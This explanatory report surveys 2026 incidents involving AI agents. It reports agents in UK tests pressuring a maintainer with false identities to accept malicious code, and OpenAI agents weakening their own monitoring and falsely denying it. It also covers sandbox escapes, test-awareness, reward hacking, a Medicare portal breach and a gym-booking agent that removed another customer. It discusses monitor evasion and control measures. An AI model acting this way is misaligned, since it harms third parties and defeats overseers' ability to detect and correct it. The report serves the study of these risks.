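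In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

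AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task within those limits.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Anthropic promised to investigate with AISI, while OpenAI said its agents had broken rules on internet access. Those rules were probably unclear to the agents, since AISI had given them open access without specific instructions on how to use it.

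### Weaker monitoring and weaker sandboxes

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases that seem to come from ordinary work rather than tests. The ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish a job, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

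These cases involved less damage than the Hugging Face incident but may be more relevant to everyday use, because nobody had asked the agents to attack anything. Monitoring is one of the main ways to detect an agent's misbehavior, so an agent that weakens it makes later problems harder to find. Two cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of routine tasks. OpenAI has disclosed other incidents outside the laboratory, including an agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal.

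Anthropic has measured a similar tendency in a test. It put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Help Net Security gives the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026):

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or passwords |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
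| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 from Mythos 5, the model behind most of the British incident, to Mythos 5.2. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce such behaviour within months. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much.

### Models that suspect a test

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of the model considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment test.

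The two results come from different tests, but combining them shows how much uncertainty suspicion could create. The overall rate of misbehaviour in a test is

$$r = s\,r_s + (1-s)\,r_u$$

where s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and r_s and r_u are its rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion. Suppose s was 96% in Anthropic's sandbox too. If suspicion made no difference, the rate without it would be the same 3.1%. If the model never misbehaved when it was suspicious, the rate without suspicion would have to be about 78% (0.031 ÷ 0.04) to produce the same result.

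There is no evidence that the true rate is anywhere near 78%. A model that mentions it may be in a test may not act on that possibility, and it might say the same in real use. But the 3.1% alone can't rule out a large difference.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If an agent concludes that the people and companies in a task are fictional, it may do things it would refuse to do in reality. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents in its incident understood that their targets were real. So researchers can't assume that agents misbehave more often in real use than in tests. Checking records of ordinary use would help, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare or too well hidden for those records to settle the question.

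### How training can produce reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each result gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program can't distinguish real success from cheating, training will reinforce both. Such cheating is called reward hacking.

Even rare cheating can quickly become common. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at an impossible task. Honest attempts fail, but the cheats get full marks, so each round of training doubles the odds of cheating. After n rounds, the odds are

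$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 2^n \times \frac{0.01}{0.99}$$

where p_n is the share of attempts that are cheats. After seven rounds, the share is about 56%. The doubling is invented, but it shows why a training task with no honest solution is dangerous.

OpenAI found evidence of this process when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. During the run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. One agent that had to recreate a software package gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. OpenAI says only that reinforcing such behaviour may have contributed to the incident, because it can't test what would have happened with different training.

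Reward-seeking is more general than reward hacking. A model that has learned one reward hack may use it only on similar tasks, while a reward-seeking model tries to work out what the grader will reward in any task and does that. Both are hard to distinguish from normal behaviour because graders usually reward roughly what users want.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. Since all the versions came from the same run, this is good evidence that the training increased reward-seeking.

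The result comes from a single run of an old model, and the experiment used artificial beliefs. Safety training might have reduced the effect. A newer paper by van der Weij and colleagues, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect the effect more widely. Its mathematical framework predicts that training on more varied tasks, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work on all of them, such as trying to please the grader, over tricks that work on only one.

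The Hugging Face incident fits this explanation well. The agents already had the flags, which would have been enough if they were only trying to steal the answers, but they kept going because of a false belief about how the grader worked. The incident involved a different model from the one in the experiment, so it doesn't directly confirm the experiment's results.

### The dispute over rogue agents

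Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training for success gives an AI system goals at several levels. It would try to complete its current task, repeat the kinds of actions that worked before, and gain abilities that make success easier in general. More capable agents would pursue the same goals more effectively.

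On this view, better security helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the next agents may be able to defeat it. The UN panel shares this concern. It calls neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but worries more that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel draws attention away from the companies responsible. In their view, the system worked as its developers built it to. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforced any rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think that companies should be liable for this, as they are for other unsafe conduct, and that holding them responsible doesn't require a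 theory of rogue machines.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also describes agents as "willingly" taking a risk for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text given its training and context, and doesn't reveal intentions. Techdirt similarly considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, although it takes researchers' concerns about the incidents seriously.

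Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that agents' reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives or goals, so quotations from it need to be read with care. But the reasoning can still help predict what an agent will do. When OpenAI ran its current monitoring software on records of the incident, it flagged the relevant activity more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight, so it may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour. The agents' actions would matter even if nobody had read their reasoning.

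The two sides are partly answering different questions. Training helps explain why agents tried to break the rules, and weak security explains why they succeeded. The evidence supports both explanations. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make the research model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, which supports the critics. But if a similar reduction cut the number of participating agents from 700 to seven, one of the seven might still find a way out and tell the others.

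The British tests are also hard to explain solely by the lack of a legitimate route, because some of the agents had a legitimate route. Some of OpenAI's agents also refused when they faced the same temptation. Accepting the alignment explanation doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a company can be fully responsible for an incident that its model's training helped cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the incidents primarily as a security failure and think existing methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. But they don't think that controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect existing methods to fail against more capable agents unless companies invest in better ones. They think additional money would probably do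 more good in control than in alignment.

They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain cautiously optimistic because the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, and because the agents were bad at hiding their traces. This is reassuring about these agents but weaker evidence about more capable ones, since an agent that hid its traces well might not appear in the record.

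### No estimate of the probability

The UN panel refused to estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its brief notes that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others highly unlikely, and concludes that no reliable estimate exists. The panel warns that this uncertainty isn't evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. Tucker and colleagues think this apparently neutral position still serves to justify concern about a contested scenario.

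Others are more willing to make forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, which is a claim about timing more than likelihood. Stix and colleagues also give no probability, but think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. The experts in the Delphi survey put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment within five years at about 17%, but there are good reasons to think this is too high.

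The panel's refusal to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is sensible. The incidents show that Deviations can happen, but most come from tests with reduced safeguards, and nobody knows how many comparable tests passed without incident. An estimate would also require predicting, among other things, how capable agents will become and how well people will defend against them. Small errors in each prediction could change the result by a factor of a hundred. Governments can still act without a reliable estimate, for example by fixing known weaknesses.

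### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its procedures several times since the incident. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and new rules for monitoring. According to Fortune, software has to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. OpenAI also began training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

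Despite these measures, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's stricter controls. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test its containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

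Removing internet access, which addresses the environment, and safer training, which addresses the goal, are both more fundamental than a faster off-switch, because shutdown speed wasn't the main problem in the summer. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, although one of its teams had noticed warning signs within days. A switch that works in 35 seconds helps only after somebody decides to press it. Even under the August rules, detection and review could take an hour, during which agents would exchange more than 400 messages at the message board's average rate.

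METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), an outside review of the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, describes several ways for an agent to avoid it. Two researchers found them in three weeks of testing. They also found that the monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring relies heavily on agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI's staff have tried to design training so that models don't learn to hide their aims there. If that fails, OpenAI will have to judge its agents mainly by what they do, which may leave less time to stop them.

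## What do agents change for national security?

A risk counts as a national security threat because of what it endangers, so malicious use, malfunction and loss of control can all qualify. The damage could look the same in all three cases, but each would call for a different response.

Governments have to deal with AI agents in their own offices and infrastructure, agents used by hostile states, and agents in military planning.

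### Agents in government and infrastructure

Agents already support important work in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States (which contributed two) published this joint guidance on 1 May 2026. They divide the security risks into five groups and give an invented scenario for each:

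- Privilege: A procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the same access. The logs show only a trusted agent approving payments.
- Design and configuration: A customer support agent checks permissions once, when it starts. An attacker who compromises its scheduling add-on can keep using those old permissions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
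- Behaviour: An insider asks a patching agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs" while it is there. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.
- Structure: A group of agents keeps passing a vague task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, and others accept them as true. One picks a malicious tool, which spreads harmful instructions to the rest.
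- Accountability: Several agents process a payment together and get it wrong. The logs are scattered, so nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

Any large company could have these problems. They threaten national security when the agent works for an electricity supplier or a defence ministry.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leaving that to the agent. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

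It is unclear how this advice applies to agents that already support critical work. An organisation that followed it strictly would have to withdraw them. A task can also be more sensitive than it looks. One of the agencies' examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings. In a defence ministry, those meetings would reveal who is working with whom. The guidance has no data on how often any of the five kinds of failure happens, so a ministry can't use it to decide which to fix first.

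An alternative is to begin with the worst outcomes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, recommends this in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to the US Department of Commerce. An agency first lists the outcomes it can't accept, then traces how an agent could cause them and removes those routes. For example, a tax office that can't accept losing its records gives no agent the power to delete them. This works whether the threat is an attacker, a bug or a misaligned goal. However, it protects only against outcomes somebody has thought of, so FDD recommends combining it with monitoring and human oversight.

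Agents can also bring in risks through add-ons. FDD cites the security firm Koi, which found 824 harmful "skills" among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent add-ons. Some gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. If an office installed 20 skills at random, the chance of getting at least one harmful one would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{824}{10{,}700}\right)^{20} \approx 80\%$$

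The calculation shows why a government might allow only add-ons it has checked, although a careful office wouldn't choose skills at random, and popular ones may be safer than average.

### The Medicare breach

Seven weeks after the guidance came out, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Services Australia didn't operate the agent, so limiting its own agents would not have helped. It needed to find and fix the flaw in its website.

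Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

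| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
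| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs, then took four more weeks to report it. The government took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

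The known damage was small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), acting prime minister Richard Marles said that the agent had accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay utterly unacceptable. He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese more cautiously said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

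Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may have been affected. The government set up a taskforce to investigate whether the breach was illegal and whether existing laws are adequate, and the Australian Signals Directorate is helping with the forensic work. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

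OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

### How an accident becomes a dispute between states

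A government that discovers an intrusion usually learns what the intruder did before it learns who sent the intruder or why. An agent that probes one health agency, moves on to another and copies non-public files looks much like a spy. For 83 days, Australia could have found the breach without knowing that a company's research agent had caused it.

Under international law, a state generally answers for a private company's actions only if it directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own, so the United States isn't automatically responsible for what OpenAI's agents do. But many lawyers argue that a state must also not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others, although states disagree about how far this duty applies online. If American companies' agents kept breaking into foreign systems and the US government did nothing, other governments could reasonably blame it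 too.

Australia and the United States are close allies, and Albanese could take his complaint straight to the company. If the agent had instead broken into a Chinese military hospital while looking for the same kind of data, Beijing would have had to decide, possibly months later, whether to believe an American company's explanation. American AI companies also work with the Pentagon, so Beijing would have found it harder to believe that the break-in was an accident.

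Quick notification would reduce this danger, and would be more useful if AI companies and governments agreed in advance whom to contact and companies kept records that outsiders could check. A government is more likely to accept that a breach was accidental if it can read the agent's original instructions.

### Agents in the hands of hostile states

Hostile states can use agents to attack and can also attack the agents that other governments use. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do most of the tactical work. Large intelligence services already employ many skilled hackers, so agents may make a bigger difference to smaller states that lack them.

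Most of the evidence on attacks against governments' agents comes from older techniques. FDD describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers installed in widely used business systems, where it went undetected for a long time. It also describes Pravda, a Russian network of disinformation websites that can influence what language models tell people about foreign affairs. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from such a site, the person reading it may doubt it. But an agent could put the claim in a briefing and save it to a shared database, where other agents would find it and cite it as confirmation.

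FDD accepts that none of these threats is unique to agents but argues that agents increase their scale. That is plausible, but FDD's examples don't include a hostile state successfully taking over a government's agent. FDD also connects BRICKSTORM and the malicious skills on ClawHub to a Chinese doctrine of weakening an enemy's decision-making before a war. BRICKSTORM would be just as useful for ordinary spying, and FDD gives no evidence that China was behind the ClawHub skills.

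Agents could also make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for habits such as working hours, favourite tools and language mistakes, but an agent can work at any hour and write fluently in most languages. In a network of agents, one may also be acting on instructions it picked up from another. An AI provider's records can help, as they did in the 2025 campaign, but not if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

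### The school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

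American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it as a system that combines data and supports decisions, and that helped officers identify priority targets and choose weapons. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

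Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

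Early reports blamed the people who had prepared the target list. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the site had probably been listed as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, on a list the military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had since been added, and a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have caught the mistake. The Decoder adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems weren't properly connected.

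Senior commanders may also have ignored warnings that intelligence was outdated. According to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources told CNN that commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had these alerts built in, so in this account people overrode a correct warning from the software.

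A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), attributes a larger role to Maven. It found that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target. It also found that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm didn't assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

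Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but that is not a finding of the inquiry.

These explanations are largely compatible. Maven could have based its recommendation on an old record, and hurried officers could then have accepted it despite the warnings. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. These findings don't rule out an error in the records, because forces can aim at a particular building that their records wrongly describe as military.

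The strike might have happened without Maven, since the same record could have misled a planner working by hand. Maven's main contribution may have been speed, because it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but analysts had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the rate doesn't show how long each one was reviewed. Still, a faster process can let a military strike more of the mislabelled sites on a list before anyone rechecks them.

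Much of the evidence that could settle this remains unpublished. An independent officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to Cohen, but the Pentagon had not released the report's findings by 26 November. By early July, the Pentagon also hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and a US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. The most useful records would show what Maven displayed about the school, whether the warnings appeared on the same screen, and how long the person who approved the strike spent looking at it.

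Even if those records show that Maven contributed to the mistake, they won't show that an autonomous agent chose to bomb a school. Maven recommends targets, and people decide whether to attack. No public account describes it ordering or carrying out the strike. The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence about what autonomous weapons would do, but it is relevant to any agent for which human approval is a safeguard, because approval may do little to prevent mistakes if the person is in a hurry and has the same bad information as the machine.

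### The cost of slow adoption

Many people in defence worry more about adopting AI too slowly. They argue that rivals won't wait, and that a country with slower software may lose a war or fail to stop an attack on its infrastructure. In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. FDD writes that its recommendations "are not a call to slow adoption", and wants the government to build better oversight while it introduces agents.

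Delays in cyber defence leave systems open to attack for longer. Suppose a ministry has to fix a newly discovered flaw on 1,000 servers. A team that fixes 100 a day needs ten days, so each server stays exposed for about five days on average. An agent that finishes in one day cuts the average to half a day. If its fix breaks 1% of the servers, ten of them stop working. The ministry might accept that for servers that run office printers but not for those that control a power station. This invented example shows how a government can adopt agents quickly for some tasks and slowly for others, which is roughly what the joint guidance recommends.

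The case for speed is weaker in the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, argues that leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. American forces struck 13,000 targets within a month, and by July their commander reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. This shows that finding targets faster can't make up for an unclear strategy, though it doesn't prove that slower targeting would have worked better.

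Supporters also argue that AI could make war less deadly for civilians. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. The evidence so far doesn't show this for targeting. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that AI made each strike more dangerous, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without the software.

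The military could get some of the benefit with much less risk by using AI to check targets instead of adding them. An agent that compares each site with recent satellite images and public records might have saved the school. If the agent could only flag sites for removal, its mistakes couldn't put a school on the list, but the military would lose some legitimate targets. Officers might also become careless if they relied on it to catch every error. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

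## Do the old risk categories still fit agents?

The Minab strike could count as a malfunction, a failure of oversight or a war crime, and much of the evidence needed to decide is still secret. A far smaller incident in Australia is also hard to classify, but enough about it is public to try several classification schemes.

### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, reportedly running on Anthropic's Claude. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent bypassed the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead.

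Andrew then asked the agent whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software didn't check who was cancelling a place, so the agent removed the customer at the top of the list. It told Andrew that it had "tested" this and that "it actually went through". He moved from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

Some details are uncertain. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, which is more than asking whether it could. He also works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story. The story is therefore poor evidence of how often agents do this, but it is still useful for testing a set of categories.

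The first labels for the case differed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treated it as goal misalignment, which suggests a fault in the agent. More specifically, the ASD classed it as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), called it "misuse", which suggests a fault in the user, and said it harmed a community by denying people fair access. The OECD doesn't treat these entries as its official view.

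Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the causes were the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the gym's broken authorisation. Researchers who want to update the old risk categories for agents differ mainly in which of these they emphasise.

### Adding agent risks to the old domains

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the Profile has seven risk domains. At least five share their names with domains in the MIT repository, and the Berkeley researchers add risks that are specific to agents:

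- Discrimination and toxicity: feedback loops that amplify bias, and new inequality between people with good agents and people with poor ones or none.
- Privacy and security: leaks from an agent's memory, and activity logs so detailed that they amount to surveillance.
- Misinformation: false claims from one agent that other agents reuse.
- Malicious actors and misuse: automation of several stages of an attack.
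- Human-computer interaction: less oversight, and humanlike behaviour that encourages people to rely on an agent too much.

A further domain, loss of control, covers agents that act faster than people can monitor, resist shutdown, or copy themselves and acquire resources.

The best argument for keeping the old risk domains is that agents mostly cause familiar harms. An applicant who loses a job because of her age suffers the same harm whether a chatbot ranked her low or an agent sent the rejection email. Older records also stay useful, and specialists in discrimination or privacy learn what to look for in agents. The old domains also cover harms that don't involve a faulty agent. If wealthy tenants' agents win every good flat, each agent may be working perfectly, so people who look only for agent failures could miss the problem.

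The gym case probably belongs under loss of control, because the agent did something its user hadn't approved. It could also go under privacy and security, because the agent exploited a software flaw. The harm in this case was a lost place in a gym class, but loss of control also includes agents that copy themselves across the internet, so anyone who uses these domains to set priorities needs a separate measure of severity.

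### A category for agents

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives agents their own category, Agentic AI. Eticas audits AI systems, and its July 2026 taxonomy has ten categories and 70 narrower risks. The Agentic AI category has two groups, one for autonomous actions and tool use and another for problems among several agents.

Giving agents their own category makes most sense for auditors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues define each specific risk so that one test procedure can cover it, and they split any risk that needs two. An auditor can test a chatbot by reading its answers but has to follow an agent through many steps, and a separate category makes that extra work hard to overlook. The category also reveals gaps in other frameworks. Of the 18 frameworks that Eticas compared with its own, 12 have a close match for its Bias and Fairness category, but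 only five have one for Agentic AI.

The gym case fits easily, because one of the paper's examples is an agent that has permission to delete things and interprets an instruction too broadly. But the label describes the kind of system, not the harm, so it would be the same if the agent had deleted a hospital's records.

The Agentic AI category also fits poorly with one of Eticas's own principles, which is to separate risks from the mechanisms that produce them. For example, worse outcomes for a protected group are a risk, and a design that excludes disabled people is one mechanism. By that logic, acting through tools looks more like a mechanism, since it can lead to a privacy breach, a security breach or an unfair decision. Eticas places some typical agent problems, such as tool misuse and memory poisoning, under Security and Misuse. A less developed category, Autonomy and Agency, covers overreliance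 and loss of meaningful human control. Someone who counted only the entries under Agentic AI would miss the problems in both of these categories.

Eticas has shown its whole process, from test to grade, for privacy and bias. In the privacy example, an old version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when it had seen no examples of such a leak, 51% after one and 84% after three. Eticas gave it an E based on the worst result. A similar worked example for agents would be better evidence that the separate category improves audits.

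### Sorting by where the danger starts

A third approach comes from research on software that monitors agents. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard model to predict where an agent's work is heading and block harmful actions before they happen. They sorted their training examples by the origin of the unsafe behaviour:

- The user has a harmful aim, such as fraud, and may disguise it as ordinary business.
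- The environment contains harmful instructions, for example in an email, a file or the agent's memory.
- The agent mishandles an innocent but imperfect request, for example by taking it too literally or overlooking a consequence.

In one example of an agent's own mistake, a user sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver. The agent later plans to update that driver for a different task, which would break the earlier set-up. No single step looks dangerous, and nobody intends harm.

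Sorting risks by origin helps a company choose a remedy. The company can close a malicious user's account, filter what an agent reads, or restrict an agent that makes poor decisions. The category of malicious use combines the first two cases.

Across four benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 7.1% with the guard model, compared with 23.0% for six other defences and 39.7% with no guard. However, Xiong and colleagues varied the training method and not the risk categories, so the results don't show whether sorting risks by origin helped.

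Andrew's request wasn't obviously malicious, so this scheme would probably attribute the gym case to the agent. That understates Andrew's responsibility a little, because anyone who jumps a queue pushes somebody else back. The scheme also has no clear place for the gym's faulty software, because its environment category covers hostile instructions rather than unintentional security flaws. Yet fixing the software would have protected customers from any agent or person who tried to exploit it.

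### Limiting autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, focus on how much control people give up. Their scale has five levels:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and what to enter into it.
4. The model decides which step comes next and when to stop.
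5. The model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems could override human control. They think semi-autonomous systems balance risks and benefits better.

Limiting autonomy can reduce risk without anyone having to predict the specific harm. Few people would have listed "assistant removes a stranger from a waiting list" among the risks of a booking tool, but a rule that the assistant must ask before changing anything other than Andrew's own bookings would still have covered it.

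Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people rise with autonomy. They drew on marketing, surveys, case studies, news reports and earlier research, and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy and consistency. They acknowledge that autonomy also brings benefits. However, they didn't measure harm at each level of autonomy, and better safeguards can outweigh the increase in risk, as with Claude Code's auto mode.

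Their scale also measures only one kind of autonomy. A coding agent that asks permission before running each command could reach level 5, while an assistant that emails strangers all night without supervision might stay at level 4 because it writes no code. Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role, would reverse that ranking. Andrew's assistant was at least level 4. It may have been level 5 if it wrote its own code to contact the gym's system, but it is unclear from the reports whether it did.

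### Five labels for one incident

The table compares these labels with the MIT repository's causal scheme. The classifications are inferred from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Likely label | What it brings out | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Profile | Loss of control, perhaps also privacy and security | The agent exceeded its authority | How small the harm was |
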